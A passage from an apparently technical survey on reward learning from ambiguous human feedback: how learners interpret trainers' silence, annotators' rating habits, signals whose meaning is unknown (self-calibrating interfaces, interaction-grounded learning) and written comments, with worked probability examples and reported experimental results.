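SABL also treats an action as simply correct or incorrect, whatever the learner usually does. It would take praise for a bad dog's detour as evidence that the detour was the target. COACH avoids that error but ignores silence, so neither method handles a trainer who both judges actions against the learner's usual behaviour and uses silence as feedback.

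### Estimating the strategy together with the task

SABL needs to know the trainer's strategy in advance, and a wrong assumption can slow learning considerably. Loftin and colleagues tested this with simulated trainers on a grid task, where the learner had to work out which of 192 possible behaviours the trainer wanted. The table shows the average number of steps this took.

| What the learner assumes | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
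| --- | --- | --- |
| The correct strategy | 65 | 51 |
| Nothing; it estimates the strategy | 69 | 76 |
| A balanced strategy | 153 | 191 |
| The opposite strategy | Usually failed | Usually failed |

A learner can safely assume that a person's feedback strategy is balanced, but it will learn slowly because it ignores every silence. If it assumes the opposite of the strategy the person actually uses, it can treat silence after a mistake as approval.

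The second row is a version called I-SABL, where the "I" stands for "inferring". It considers every combination of task and strategy, adds up the probabilities over all strategies, and prefers the task that best explains the feedback. Explicit signals show which actions are correct in some situations, and the trainer's behaviour after those actions shows what the trainer's silence means elsewhere.

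For example, suppose a dog has two possible moves and starts out thinking its trainer is equally likely to be balanced, reward-focused or punishment-focused, with the rates above and ε = 0.05. At this point the dog can learn nothing from silence, because the reward-focused and punishment-focused readings cancel out. When a rat comes from the left, the dog runs left and gets praise. The next time a rat comes from the left, the dog runs right and gets silence. It is now 98% confident that left was correct, and its belief that the trainer is reward-focused has risen from 33% to 87%. If a rat then comes from a new direction and the dog's move meets with silence, the dog can be 84% confident that the move was wrong.

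With many situations there are too many combinations to check one by one. I-SABL therefore alternates between two steps: it estimates the strategy from its current guess about the task, then improves the guess by choosing, for each situation, the action with the highest score:

score = a × (praises − criticisms) + b × silences

The weight a is positive if the trainer is right more often than not. The weight b is positive if the trainer's silence tends to mean approval and negative if it tends to mean disapproval, so how each trainer's silence counts depends on their own record.

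Loftin and colleagues tested both algorithms on volunteers, who taught a cartoon dog to chase rats arriving from 12 points around the screen. The first study compared SABL with two methods that score praise as +1 and criticism as −1. The dog learned the whole task in 53% of sessions with SABL, against 17% and 19% with the other two. SABL assumed a balanced strategy in this study and so ignored silence, which means its lead must have come from other differences, such as treating signals as evidence instead of numerical amounts, or using only the last signal after each action so that people could correct a mistake.

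In the second study, which does bear on silence, the dog learned the whole task in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and in 23% with SABL. The two were about equally fast at reaching 50% and 75% accuracy. I-SABL did better only later, as expected if it first needs explicit signals to learn the strategy. The study was small, with 26 people completing at least one session.

The researchers had recruited dog trainers, which also suited I-SABL. Across both studies, 125 of 227 sessions were reward-focused, 93 were balanced, and only nine were punishment-focused or inactive. Among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, 86% of sessions in the first three experiments were balanced and 11% were reward-focused. I-SABL would probably have less of an advantage over SABL with those workers, because they left fewer silences to interpret. But the simulations suggest that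 it would do little worse than SABL, since the two performed about equally when the trainer was balanced.

### Habits on a rating form

Annotators who fill in forms also differ in how they use them. Suppose one annotator uses the comment line mainly to complain, writing on 60% of the outputs they think faulty and 5% of the rest. If they think half of all outputs are faulty, a blank comment line lowers the chance that they found a fault from 50% to about 30%. For a colleague who comments mainly to praise, a blank line would raise that chance. People's reasons for skipping items can vary just as much.

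People also use rating scales differently. Suppose one annotator gives a 4 or 5 to 10% of outputs and another gives them to 60%. If both saw similar outputs, and quality follows a bell curve, the first person's cutoff for a 4 is 1.28 standard deviations above average quality and the second person's is 0.25 below it. A reward model that treats their 4s as equal will underrate outputs the first person liked and overrate outputs the second person found only acceptable.

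Baur and colleagues' formula for ratings places thresholds between the points of the scale, and it could account for this if each annotator had their own thresholds. Comparisons avoid part of the problem, because an annotator who is equally strict with both outputs can still say which is better. But people will still differ in how readily they use the ends of a scale such as "slightly better" to "much better".

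### Why habits are hard to estimate

Many annotators give too few responses to reveal a habit, so the learner has to rely on assumptions about people in general. Suppose a new trainer, who must be either balanced or reward-focused, stays silent after an action known to be wrong. Among the Mechanical Turk workers who trained a dog, 151 sessions were balanced and 25 were reward-focused. If the learner starts from that mix, this one silence raises the probability that the trainer is reward-focused from 14% to 60%. If it starts from the volunteers' mix, the probability rises from 57% to 92%. After a second such silence, the probabilities are 93% and 99%, so the starting mix soon matters less.

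Rating habits take more data to learn because there are more thresholds to estimate. A common remedy is to start with the group's average for each person and move towards their own as ratings arrive. If the group average counts as ten ratings, an annotator's own ratings get one third of the weight after five ratings and 90% after ninety.

Habits also change during training. People sent Sophie more messages per action over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected fewer as the novelty wore off. Several said they had realised their feedback was working. People also used the object-specific messages less over time, having noticed that these had no special effect. In Loftin and colleagues' first study, people kept to one strategy in about 85% of sessions, and the most common change was from reward-focused to balanced.

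The meaning of a person's silence can change even if they never start criticising mistakes. One volunteer at first rewarded every correct move and ignored mistakes, then rewarded only some correct moves, at random, once the dog had improved. Suppose this person's rate of silence after correct moves rose from 10% to 70%, while they stayed silent after every mistake. A silence would then imply a 59% chance of a mistake, down from 91%. A learner that still used the old figure would take many of its correct moves for mistakes. Giving recent responses more weight helps the learner adjust to such changes, but leaves it less data for estimating how the person gives feedback.

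A person's feedback habits can also be impossible to distinguish from their opinion of the work. If a trainer has always been silent, the learner can't tell whether they are reward-focused and dislike everything, or punishment-focused and satisfied. Similarly, if a nurse gives a set of medical answers an average rating of 2 where other annotators give 4, she may be a strict rater, or she may see errors that the others miss. Subtracting each person's average before training would correct for strictness, but would also remove her judgement that the answers are bad.

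To tell the two explanations apart, the developer needs ratings of some items whose quality is already known, such as answers that several doctors have checked. More ratings of the same answers won't help, because both explanations predict the same numbers. If the nurse also gives low marks to the checked answers that are good, she is probably strict. If she rates those answers as highly as everyone else does, the developer should keep her 2s as they are and recheck the 4s.

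## Learning from signals whose meaning is unknown

The nurse's ratings were hard to interpret, but the learner at least knew that a 2 was a lower mark than a 4. Sometimes a learner doesn't know even that. Suppose an annotator leaves both boxes empty and draws a star beside one of the outputs. The star could mean "this one is better", "this one has a problem" or "come back to this later". The developer doesn't know what a star means or which outputs the annotator liked, though knowing either would make it possible to work out the other.

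Leike and colleagues describe this difficulty, for reward modelling in general, as a bootstrapping problem. They argue that algorithms should eventually adapt to the way people give feedback, but ask how to train an algorithm to interpret feedback when it cannot yet interpret any. They suggest, but did not test, starting with well-established feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations, and using what the system already understands to learn each new kind.

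### Building on feedback the learner understands

*Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) shows how a robot can learn from signals whose meaning it hasn't been given. The robot had a reward function and received "correct" or "wrong" feedback whose meaning was already defined. A teacher could also make gestures that each stood for an action. The robot could tell the gestures apart and treated them as instructions, but it had no information about which action each one meant.

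Suppose the teacher makes the same gesture at three junctions in a maze. By trial and error, the robot finds that turning left is correct at two of them. It can then guess that the gesture means "turn left" and do so at the third junction without experimenting. In simulated sorting and maze tasks, and on a real robot, the gestures sped up learning and reduced the number of teaching signals the robot needed.

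A developer can learn what an annotator's stars mean in the same way if the annotator also ticks boxes on some of the starred items. But the robot started with the information that every gesture was an instruction, whereas the developer doesn't know whether a star is a judgement of the outputs at all.

### Finding the reading that stays consistent

A learner can sometimes succeed without understanding any of the feedback it receives. *Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces* (Grizou, 2022) demonstrates this with a keypad for entering a PIN. The screen shows the digits 0 to 9, some in yellow and the rest in grey. The user presses a yellow or a grey button to report the colour of the digit they want. The colours then change, and after three or four presses only one digit matches every press.

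Grizou then removes the colours from the buttons. The user privately decides which button means yellow and which means grey, so the software is given neither the digit nor the code. It is programmed on the basis that each button has only one meaning. For each digit, it works out what the buttons would have meant if the user had wanted that digit, and rejects the digit if any button would have had to mean both colours.

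The table shows four invented rounds with only four digits. The user wants 1 and has decided that left means yellow and right means grey. Each cell gives the digit's colour in that round, which is also what the button pressed must have meant if the user wanted that digit.

| Round | Button pressed | If the digit is 1 | If it is 2 | If it is 3 | If it is 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Left | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Grey |
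| 2 | Right | Grey | Yellow | Grey | Yellow |
| 3 | Left | Yellow | Grey | Yellow | Grey |
| 4 | Right | Grey | Grey | Yellow | Yellow |

The first two rounds rule out nothing, because the user has pressed each button only once. Round 3 rules out 2, because the left button would have meant yellow and then grey. Round 4 rules out 3, because the right button would have meant grey and then yellow.

The digit 4 is still possible. Its colour was always the opposite of 1's, so it fits every press equally well if the buttons' meanings are reversed. More rounds like these would never separate the two, so the software has to give 1 and 4 the same colour. If both are yellow in round 5, the user presses left. That press fits 1, but if the digit were 4, the left button would have to have changed its meaning. The software has then identified both the digit and the buttons' meanings, so it can identify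 the next digit faster.

Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues describe the same problem in *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, using a T-shaped maze. The goal is at one end of the crossbar, but the learner doesn't know which. A person signals whether each move is right or wrong, in a code the learner doesn't know either. If the learner only moves along the crossbar, every move that is right for one goal is wrong for the other, so the signals fit either goal if their meanings are swapped. Going up the stem is right for both goals, so moves there reveal the code but not the goal, and the learner needs to move in both parts of the maze.

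The PIN method also has trouble with people who use more symbols than they need. Grizou shows that someone with four buttons can keep their presses consistent with two digits indefinitely by using a different button for each combination of the two digits' colours. After more than 36 presses, the software still could not identify which digit the person wanted, although people are unlikely to press buttons this way by accident.

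If the user in the table had pressed the wrong button in round 3, the software would have rejected the correct digit for good. Drawings and sounds also never repeat exactly, so there may be no identical signals to compare. For these signals, Grizou replaces strict elimination with a test of how well the labels can be predicted. For each candidate digit, the software labels every drawing with the colour that digit implies. It then trains a classifier, a program that sorts signals into groups, on some of the labelled drawings and checks how well the classifier predicts the labels of the rest. The correct digit should produce the most predictable labels.

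### Tests with brain signals

Grizou and Iturrate's group tested a similar method on recordings of brain activity from people who had watched a device move towards or away from a goal and mentally judged each move. The brain responds differently to correct moves and mistakes, but the signals are noisy and vary between people. Systems that use these signals normally need a calibration session of 30 to 40 minutes, in which the person judges moves whose correctness is already known.

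In one test, a learner moved around a grid of 25 squares, any of which could be the goal. For each move, the researchers drew a matching signal from recordings, and the learner had to find the goal without knowing which signals meant "correct". The learner allowed for the person giving feedback being wrong 10% of the time. In one run, it identified its first goal by step 85 and its second by step 134, while a system with a 400-step calibration was still collecting labelled signals.

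The self-calibrating learner's first choice of goal was always correct. With the clearest signals, the calibrated systems' first choice was correct only about three-quarters of the time. This comparison favours the self-calibrating learner, because the calibrated systems never updated their classifiers after calibration. With artificial signals that even a calibrated classifier read correctly less than 60% of the time, the self-calibrating learner did not become confident of any goal within 500 steps, so it failed without settling on a wrong one.

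Learners that chose moves to reduce their uncertainty about both the goal and the signals learned fastest. Those that always headed for the most likely goal rarely gathered enough evidence to tell the goals apart. An annotation project could also gather too little evidence if it showed people only close comparisons, where nobody knows the right answer.

All the signals came from earlier recordings, so the people could not react to the learner. Grizou and colleagues note that real users might change their signals if they thought the system was misunderstanding them.

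### Learning from reactions alone

These methods need a list of possible tasks, but *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) does not. In its setting, a learner sees a situation, chooses an action and observes a reaction. The action earns a reward of 1 or 0, which the learner never sees. For example, a smart speaker might play a song and hear its owner make a noise, without knowing whether the noise means pleasure or annoyance.

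The learner looks for two things at once: a policy, which chooses an action for each situation, and a decoder, which gives each reaction a value from 0 to 1. It relies on three assumptions:

1. The reaction contains information about the hidden reward.
2. Once the reward is fixed, the reaction does not depend on the situation or the action. The owner makes the same annoyed noise at a wrong song as at a wrong weather report.
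3. Actions chosen at random usually earn little.

The learner can't simply maximise the decoded reward, because a decoder that gives every reaction a 1 would always win. It instead maximises the amount by which its policy's decoded reward exceeds that of random actions. Under the second assumption, this score equals

(V − V_random) × Δ

where V is how often the policy really succeeds and V_random is how often random actions do. Δ is how much higher the decoder values reactions to success than reactions to failure. It is 1 for a perfect decoder and −1 for one that has approval and disapproval the wrong way round.

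A reversed decoder can also get a positive score. If the policy always fails, both factors are negative, so their product is positive. The third assumption makes this score lower than the correct decoder's, as the table shows for tasks with one right option.

| Options | Random actions succeed | Correct decoder, best policy | Reversed decoder, worst policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |
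| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the learner has ten options, random choice displeases the person 90% of the time, so the learner's results can differ greatly from random only if it pleases them. Xie and colleagues point out that random choice is never bad enough when there are only two options. The learner then cannot tell whether it is pleasing or displeasing the person, because both differ from random choice by the same amount. This matters for a form that asks people to choose between A and B.

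Xie and colleagues show why a simpler approach, sorting the reactions into groups and assuming that the rarest one means approval, can fail. Suppose the learner has ten options, and the person shows a picture of a 7 when it picks the right one and a random other digit when it picks a wrong one. If the learner acts at random, every digit appears 10% of the time, so none is rarer than another. But a good policy can make the 7 appear every time, a gain of 90 percentage points, while no policy can make a 3 appear more than 11% of the time. The learner can therefore work out which reaction means approval by finding the one it can reliably produce.

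They tested the method on a standard set of handwritten digits. The learner had to name the digit in an image, and received a picture of a 1 if it was right and a 0 if it was wrong, without being told what these meant. It reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for a learner that received the reward directly and 90.6% for one trained on the correct labels. Having to infer what the pictures meant lowered accuracy by about three points, which is less than the variation between runs. But the pictures were designed to satisfy all three assumptions.

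### When reactions depend on more than the reward

Real reactions often break the second assumption. An annotator may repeat part of an answer while commenting on it, or write more about some subjects than others.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) lets the reaction depend on the action as well as the reward. The original method fails in this setting, as an example based on the paper's shows. A learner has to name a number from 1 to 10, and the user repeats the number if it is wrong but says the next one up if it is right. A learner that always says "two" will hear "two" 90% of the time, compared with 10% for one that guesses at random. The original method would treat "two" as approval and settle on that policy. It would give the perfect policy a score of zero, because that policy produces every reaction equally often, just as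 random guessing does.

The newer method handles each action separately. For example, it takes all the occasions when the learner said "two" and splits the reactions into the two groups that best match the situations. This shows which reactions belong together, but not which group means approval. If saying "two" at random is usually wrong, the larger group must mean disapproval.

The researchers simulated brain scans of someone who imagines a 7, 8 or 9, sees the learner's guess, and judges whether it matches. Each scan mixed the sight of the number with the judgement. With 1% noise, the newer method guessed correctly 89.1% of the time and the original one 32.6%, about the same as chance. With 10% noise, the newer method's accuracy fell to 64.3%. It also did better than the original on 271 ordinary classification datasets, though its average accuracy was 35.7%, against 58.0% for a learner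 that was given the rewards. On the 83 largest datasets, the difference was smaller (50.1% against 58.4%), so much of the difficulty seems to be a lack of data.

In other work, the reaction may depend on the person or the situation. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (2022) applies this to recommendations, where two equally satisfied users may behave differently. It also reports that, on real data from a working product, a learner that recognised only satisfaction and dissatisfaction sometimes maximised obviously negative signals because it could not represent indifference. The researchers added a third state for indifference. A developer who decodes annotators' marks should likewise not assume that every mark means either "good" or "bad".

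*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) presents a method, with mathematical guarantees, that infers the learner's action from the user's reaction. Suppose a learner picks one of ten options at random, and only one is right. If the user approves, the learner picked the right option. If the user disapproves, it picked one of the other nine, each with probability 1/9. Approval is therefore the reaction that best reveals what the learner did. With only two options, both reactions reveal the learner's choice completely, so the method can't tell which reaction is approval.

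Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, extend this to tasks with several steps, such as a conversation in which the user reacts only at the end. They report that their method learned individual users' goals in a simulated task and on real booking data. They guarantee that the total reward lost over T conversations grows at most roughly in proportion to T^(3/4). Halving the average loss could therefore take sixteen times as many conversations, far more than one annotator will provide.

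Zhang and colleagues also identify situations that no learner can decode. If a conversation has gone so badly that every possible reply would disappoint the user equally, the user's reactions can't show how bad it is, so the developer has to supply that value. They cite Xu and others' 2025 extension to written feedback, which assumes a reliable way to verify what the signals mean. Each of these methods needs some outside information to tell approval from disapproval.

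### Decoding a reversed scale

A form that asks people to choose between A and B has the same weakness as the PIN table. Suppose A's reward is higher by d, so an annotator who reads the form correctly marks A with probability σ(d). Now suppose instead that every reward is reversed, making the gap −d, and that the annotator marks A to mean "B is better". The annotator then marks A with probability σ(−(−d)), which is also σ(d). Both explanations predict the same data, so the developer cannot distinguish them by collecting more comparisons.

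Comparing annotators with their colleagues can expose one person who has the scale backwards. It can't expose the error if a translator has swapped the labels on every Polish copy of the form and only Polish speakers judge the Polish outputs, because those annotators would agree with each other. The reward model would then learn the opposite of what they meant.

Items with known answers solve both problems. They serve the same purpose as moves in the stem of the T, where the right answer is the same whatever the person's goal. Grizou describes the equivalent for the keypad, which is to ask the user to type a 1 so that each press shows what that button means.

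The number of known items needed depends on what else could explain an annotator's wrong answers. Suppose that 88% of annotators read the scale correctly and get 95% of the known items right, 2% read it backwards and get 5% right, and 10% answer carelessly and get half right. The table shows what the developer should believe about someone who gets every known item wrong.

| Known items, all wrong | Reads correctly | Careless | Reads backwards |
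| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 2 | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| 5 | Under 1% | 17% | 83% |
| 8 | Under 1% | 3% | 97% |

Two wrong answers show that there is a problem, but carelessness is still a more likely cause than a reversed scale. It takes about eight wrong answers to be confident that the scale is reversed. If the annotator gets one of those eight right, the probability of a reversed scale falls to 64%. This matters because a careless annotator's answers contain little usable information, unlike those of an annotator who reversed the scale.

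A developer can easily make some of these items by pairing a sensible answer with an answer to a different question. This borrows the assumption that random actions usually earn little, since the answer to a different question will nearly always be worse. The items should appear throughout the labelling task, because an annotator may reread the instructions halfway through and start using the scale correctly.

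### Decoding an unexplained symbol

The same calculation works for the star. Suppose its three possible meanings are equally likely at first. Suppose also that, on items whose better output is known, the star is on that output 90% of the time if it means "better", 10% if it means "problem", and 50% if it means "come back later". If five of six stars are on the better output, the probability that a star means "better" is 79%. If ten of twelve are, it rises to 93%.

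An unusual symbol may not appear on enough items with known answers to reveal its meaning. For example, if an annotator stars 5% of 400 items and a tenth of the items have known answers, only about two of the 20 stars will fall on those items.

Colleagues' ordinary ticks can then stand in for known answers, following Leike and colleagues' suggestion to build on feedback the system can already interpret. Ticks are less reliable than known answers, but there are many more of them. Suppose that stars meaning "better" would fall on the output a colleague preferred 73% of the time. If 15 of the 20 stars do, the probability that a star means "better" is again 93%.

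A developer who has decoded one symbol should still treat a new one as unknown. Grizou gives the example of a user who taps the left of a blank map for yellow and the middle for grey. A classifier trained on those taps would probably label the right side grey too, because it is nearer to the grey taps. The user then starts tapping there for yellow. Grizou's software can handle this because it keeps testing each digit against all the taps, including the new ones, so its first map can still change.

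## Reading written comments

A written comment is easier to interpret than a star because the developer knows what the words usually mean. It can also contain more information than a tick. "B is more accurate and easier to follow" mentions two qualities that matter for many other outputs too, but a reward model trained on ticks cannot use those words. A developer can use the comment as evidence about which qualities earn reward, record it as the standard the annotator applied, or train the language model on the text itself.

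### Comments as evidence about features

Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, had 104 pairs of people play a game. One player steered a robot that collected coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points, but could not see their values. The second player could see the values and, after each of ten rounds, typed whatever they liked. In 63% of rounds the second player judged what the robot had just done ("Not a good move"), in 34% they described a feature ("I think Yellow is bad"), and in 6% they named a better action ("Top left would have been better"). Some rounds contained more than one kind of comment.

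The researchers' method splits each comment into a sentiment score ζ and a list f of the features it concerns. For "Not a good move", f covers every colour and shape the robot had just collected. For "I think Yellow is bad", it contains only yellow. If w is the value of each feature to the person, then

ζ = f · w + random error

Bayesian linear regression estimates w from the comments. The prior for each value in w has mean 0 and variance 25, and the learner updates it after every comment. The random error has variance 0.5.

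The same method could work on an annotation form. Suppose an annotator calls a long, accurate answer "fairly good", a comment that scores 2, and later calls another answer "too long", a comment that scores −4. After the first comment, the learner assigns accuracy and length a value of 1.9 each, because the comment doesn't show which of them the annotator liked. After the second, it assigns length −3.8 and accuracy 7.2, because the annotator liked the first answer despite its length. The learner can apply these values to outputs that nobody has compared.

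Sumers and colleagues tested three artificial learners with 148 new participants. The "literal" learner used the method as described. The "pragmatic" learner added two assumptions about conversation: that naming a feature without an opinion ("pink circles") is praise, and that features a person doesn't mention are probably not worth pursuing. The third learner was a neural network trained on the earlier games to predict the values directly.

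| Learner | Average share of the highest possible score |
| --- | --- |
| Literal | 34.7% |
| Neural network | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

The human learners also saw their scores, information that the programs lacked, so the pragmatic learner did well. But its second assumption suits a game with a few colours and shapes better than annotation, where someone who praises an answer's clarity has not implied that accuracy is unimportant.

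The neural network misread negative descriptions of features, which were rare in its training data. Annotators may well write many such descriptions, so a developer should check that an interpreter can handle them. The other two learners used hand-made word lists to recognise shapes, colours and corners of the screen. No such list exists for comments on legal advice or poetry, so a developer would probably find the features with a language model, which will also make mistakes.

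A comment can also explain a tick. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box big enough for toys. In every comparison, the annotator chooses a large red box over a small blue one. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to favour red, and would then score a small red box above a large blue one. The annotator's reason, "it picks up the large box", rules out colour as the explanation.

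Their method represents both the robot's behaviour and the annotator's reason as lists of numbers, then splits the behaviour's numbers into a part that matches the reason and a remainder. Training makes the first part explain which option the annotator ticked. One version also pushes the remainder's reward to be equal for both options, while a looser version only requires the remainder to matter less. In simulated tasks, the reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when misleading cues such as colour changed. But people don't always know or report why they chose something. If an annotator gives a reason that wasn't the real one, the method will still push the reward to depend on it.

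Letting annotators pick reasons from a list avoids the problem of interpreting free text. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) collected 350 comparisons of a simulated robot's routes, with tags such as "safe clearance" and "shorter path". A reward model learned to predict both the choice and the tags. Adding its reward to the task's own reward raised the robot's success rate from 67.5% to 77.5%. The baseline used no human feedback, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the tags and how much from the choices. Tags also bring back the original difficulty, since an annotator may have a reason that isn't on the list.

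### Keeping the annotator's standard

Reducing a comment to one overall reward can create a contradiction where the annotator saw none. Someone might tick A and write "B is more accurate" because they think B wins on accuracy and A wins overall. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) keep such judgements separate. Their annotators watch two videos of a robot, name a standard such as "speed" or "hygiene", and choose the better video by that standard. They can name several standards for the same pair.

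A single reward model takes both the video and the name of the standard, l, as input:

P(A preferred by standard l) = σ(r(A, l) − r(B, l))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a separate reward for each standard. Because the standard is kept as text, the model can use its earlier training on language to treat "fast" and "speed" as similar. A second model, which controls the robot, learns to act according to a list of standards and target scores. A user can then ask for a different balance of standards without retraining the second model.

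In one task, the robot had to put toast on a plate. It might use its gripper, which is unhygienic, or use the spatula and drop the toast. Asking which attempt is better overall forces the annotator to weigh hygiene against competence. When annotators could name their own standards, they used 41 labels across 295 pairs of videos and made about five judgements per pair. The robot trained on these judgements succeeded in 70% of attempts. A robot trained on one overall preference per pair never succeeded. Collecting about as many overall preferences as there were separate judgements raised its success rate only to 10%, so the number of labels alone doesn't explain the result.

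Across four real tasks, the average success rate was 75%, against 37% for the next best method, which imitated demonstrations and successful attempts. One task was to put a cube in whichever bowl the user named, which suits a method that accepts instructions, but without that task the averages are still 73% and 40%. However, each method had only 20 attempts per task, and annotators wrote their own standards only for the toast task. The researchers chose the standards for the other three.

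Annotators also gave each label about 1.85 times as fast as an overall preference, because they watched the videos once and then made several judgements. They did not necessarily finish each pair sooner. When annotators called two videos equivalent on a criterion, Torne and colleagues dropped that label, which loses the evidence that ties provide.

If an annotator ticks A but praises B's accuracy and clarity, a developer could record a preference for A overall and for B on each of those two standards, since all three preferences can be true at once. The developer must still decide how much each standard should count when training a system that serves everyone, and there is rarely enough information in the comment to decide that.

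### Adding a missing context

A comment may also limit when a judgement applies. "A is better for a beginner" doesn't mean that A is better overall. Suppose A's reward is higher by 2 for beginners, B's is higher by 1 for everyone else, and 30% of users are beginners. The average gap is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, so B is slightly better overall. If the annotators all had beginners in mind and the developer stores only their choices and not their comments, the reward model will learn that A leads by 2.

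Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, propose first identifying the context and then predicting the preference within it. They prove that the error in the estimated reward gap is at most the sum of two parts:

- the error the model would make if it had the true context
- the difference between the model's predictions for the true context and for the one it guessed

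A comment that states the context removes the second part if the developer reads it correctly. The model still has to use the context well. To test this, the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to write more than 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference. In one, a user asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and the better opening depends on whether the user wants nutrition and history or the effect on the food industry.

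Without the context, nobody can do better than chance on these examples. A seven-billion-parameter reward model went from 51.0% to 86.7% accuracy when given a one-sentence criterion, and a version trained on similar examples reached 98.5%. The examples were designed to be easy with the context, so real comments will probably help less.

Guessing the context helped much less. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the trained model's accuracy rose from 77.2% without a context to 78.1% with one that GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and the two outputs. Annotators can supply information that is missing from the prompt and outputs, such as whom they imagined asking the question.

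An annotator may have the same kind of user in mind throughout a project. Pitis and colleagues used five invented user profiles to test whether earlier choices could reveal such a lasting context. Accuracy averaged 52.8% with no profile, 76.2% with a profile inferred from 32 choices, and 80.3% with the true profile. So if an annotator writes "for a beginner" on several items, a developer could check whether that context also explains their other ticks, though it would be unsafe to assume so.

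### Training on the words themselves

A developer can also skip the reward model and train a language model directly on comments. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, show the model a prompt together with the comment that an output received, and train it to produce that output. After training, the user puts the comment they would like to be able to make in front of the prompt. The model aims for

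P(output | prompt, comment) ∝ P(output | prompt) × P(comment | prompt, output)

Suppose a model gives a clear, correct answer 10% of the time, a wordy but correct one 30% and a wrong one 60%. If annotators would write "correct and clear" on 80%, 10% and 2% of these answers respectively, asking the model for an answer that would get that comment raises the share of clear, correct answers to 66% and cuts wrong ones to 10%. The model learns from bad outputs as well as good ones, because the comments show which is which. It can also learn from mixed comments such as "correct but wordy" without anyone having to score them.

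Luo and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on math problems. Its average accuracy on five tests rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after training on stored comments. They then asked it for new answers that would get good comments, collected fresh comments on those answers, and trained it again. This raised accuracy to 38.7%, close to the 38.4% reached by GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that uses scores.

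The model responded to the words. On one test, it answered 68.5% of questions correctly when asked for a fully positive comment and 17.1% when asked for a fully negative one. But another language model, GPT-5-nano, wrote all the comments, and accuracy fell by 2.5 points when it imitated casual users instead of professional reviewers. Comments praising brevity made the answers shorter and shorter and training unstable, so the researchers filtered those comments out.

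The method also relied partly on scores. The researchers chose one correct and one incorrect answer to each question for the first round of training, and used numerical scores to select the positive comments for the second. A project with only annotators' remarks would have to make these selections some other way.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods for training a model with comments that will not be available after training. In one, the model answers, reads a comment and tries again, then learns to give the improved answer at the first attempt. In the other, the model learns to predict the comment as an extra task.

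Learning from text can in principle be much faster than learning from a score. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) analyse a problem with L steps and S options at each step. The difficulty of learning the solution grows in proportion to the amounts below.

| Feedback | Difficulty | With 5 steps and 10 options |
| --- | --- | --- |
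| Whether the whole answer is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first mistake | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first mistake | L | 5 |
| The full solution | Constant | Constant |

A comment such as "The third step is wrong" is far more useful than a low mark. The guarantee assumes that the learner can tell which explanations are consistent with a comment, and that the comments are not systematically misleading. With real annotators, a developer has to test both assumptions. Training directly on text makes the first assumption harder to test because it leaves no separate record of how the model interpreted each comment.

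### When the tick and the comment disagree

Such a record is useful for a response like the fourth example form, with a tick for A and a comment praising B. Suppose the developer uses a language model as an interpreter, which reads the comment and reports which output it favours. The rates here are invented:

- 3% of ticks land in the wrong box.
- If the person prefers B, the interpreter reads the comment as favouring B 90% of the time.
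- If the person prefers A, it reads the comment as favouring B 5% of the time.

| The person prefers | Ticks A | Interpreter reads B | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.97 | 0.05 | 0.0485 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.0270 |

If A and B were equally likely at first, the probability that the person prefers B is 0.0270 / (0.0270 + 0.0485), or 0.36, so the tick is probably right. If the interpreter's error rate is 1% instead of 5%, the probability rises to 0.74 and the comment is probably right. At about 2.8%, the two are equally likely to be right. Which one to trust therefore depends on this error rate, so the developer has to measure it.

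A small check is not enough, because an interpreter with a 5% error rate has a 36% chance of making no mistakes on 20 comments. On 200 comments from people known to prefer A, it would make about ten mistakes, while an interpreter with a 1% error rate would make about two.

The developer also has to compare the readings with what people preferred, not just with what they wrote. If someone who prefers A mentions B's strengths only to be fair, an interpreter that reads the comment as favouring B is still wrong about the preference. The 5% has to include these cases.

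The calculation assumes that, given the annotator's preference, a mistaken tick and a misleading reading of the comment are independent. This can fail if difficult pairs produce both more mistaken ticks and vaguer comments. It can also fail if an annotator mixes up the two outputs, because the tick and the comment will then both be wrong, and the developer will see two pieces of evidence that agree.

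Showing the interpreter the tick also breaks the assumption, because the interpreter can easily read a vague comment as agreeing with the tick. Pitis and colleagues found a related effect in the Arena data, where accuracy was 90.9% when GPT-4 wrote the context after seeing which output the user had chosen and 78.1% when it wrote the context without seeing the choice. Some of that gain may come from contexts that revealed the user's choice.

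A probability of 0.36 for B gives a soft label of 0.64 for A, which is better than a full vote for either. Other evidence can change these probabilities. If previous comparisons already put A ahead by 1, the 0.74 in the second case drops to 0.51, and going back to the annotator may be worthwhile.

### When the interpreter substitutes its own opinion

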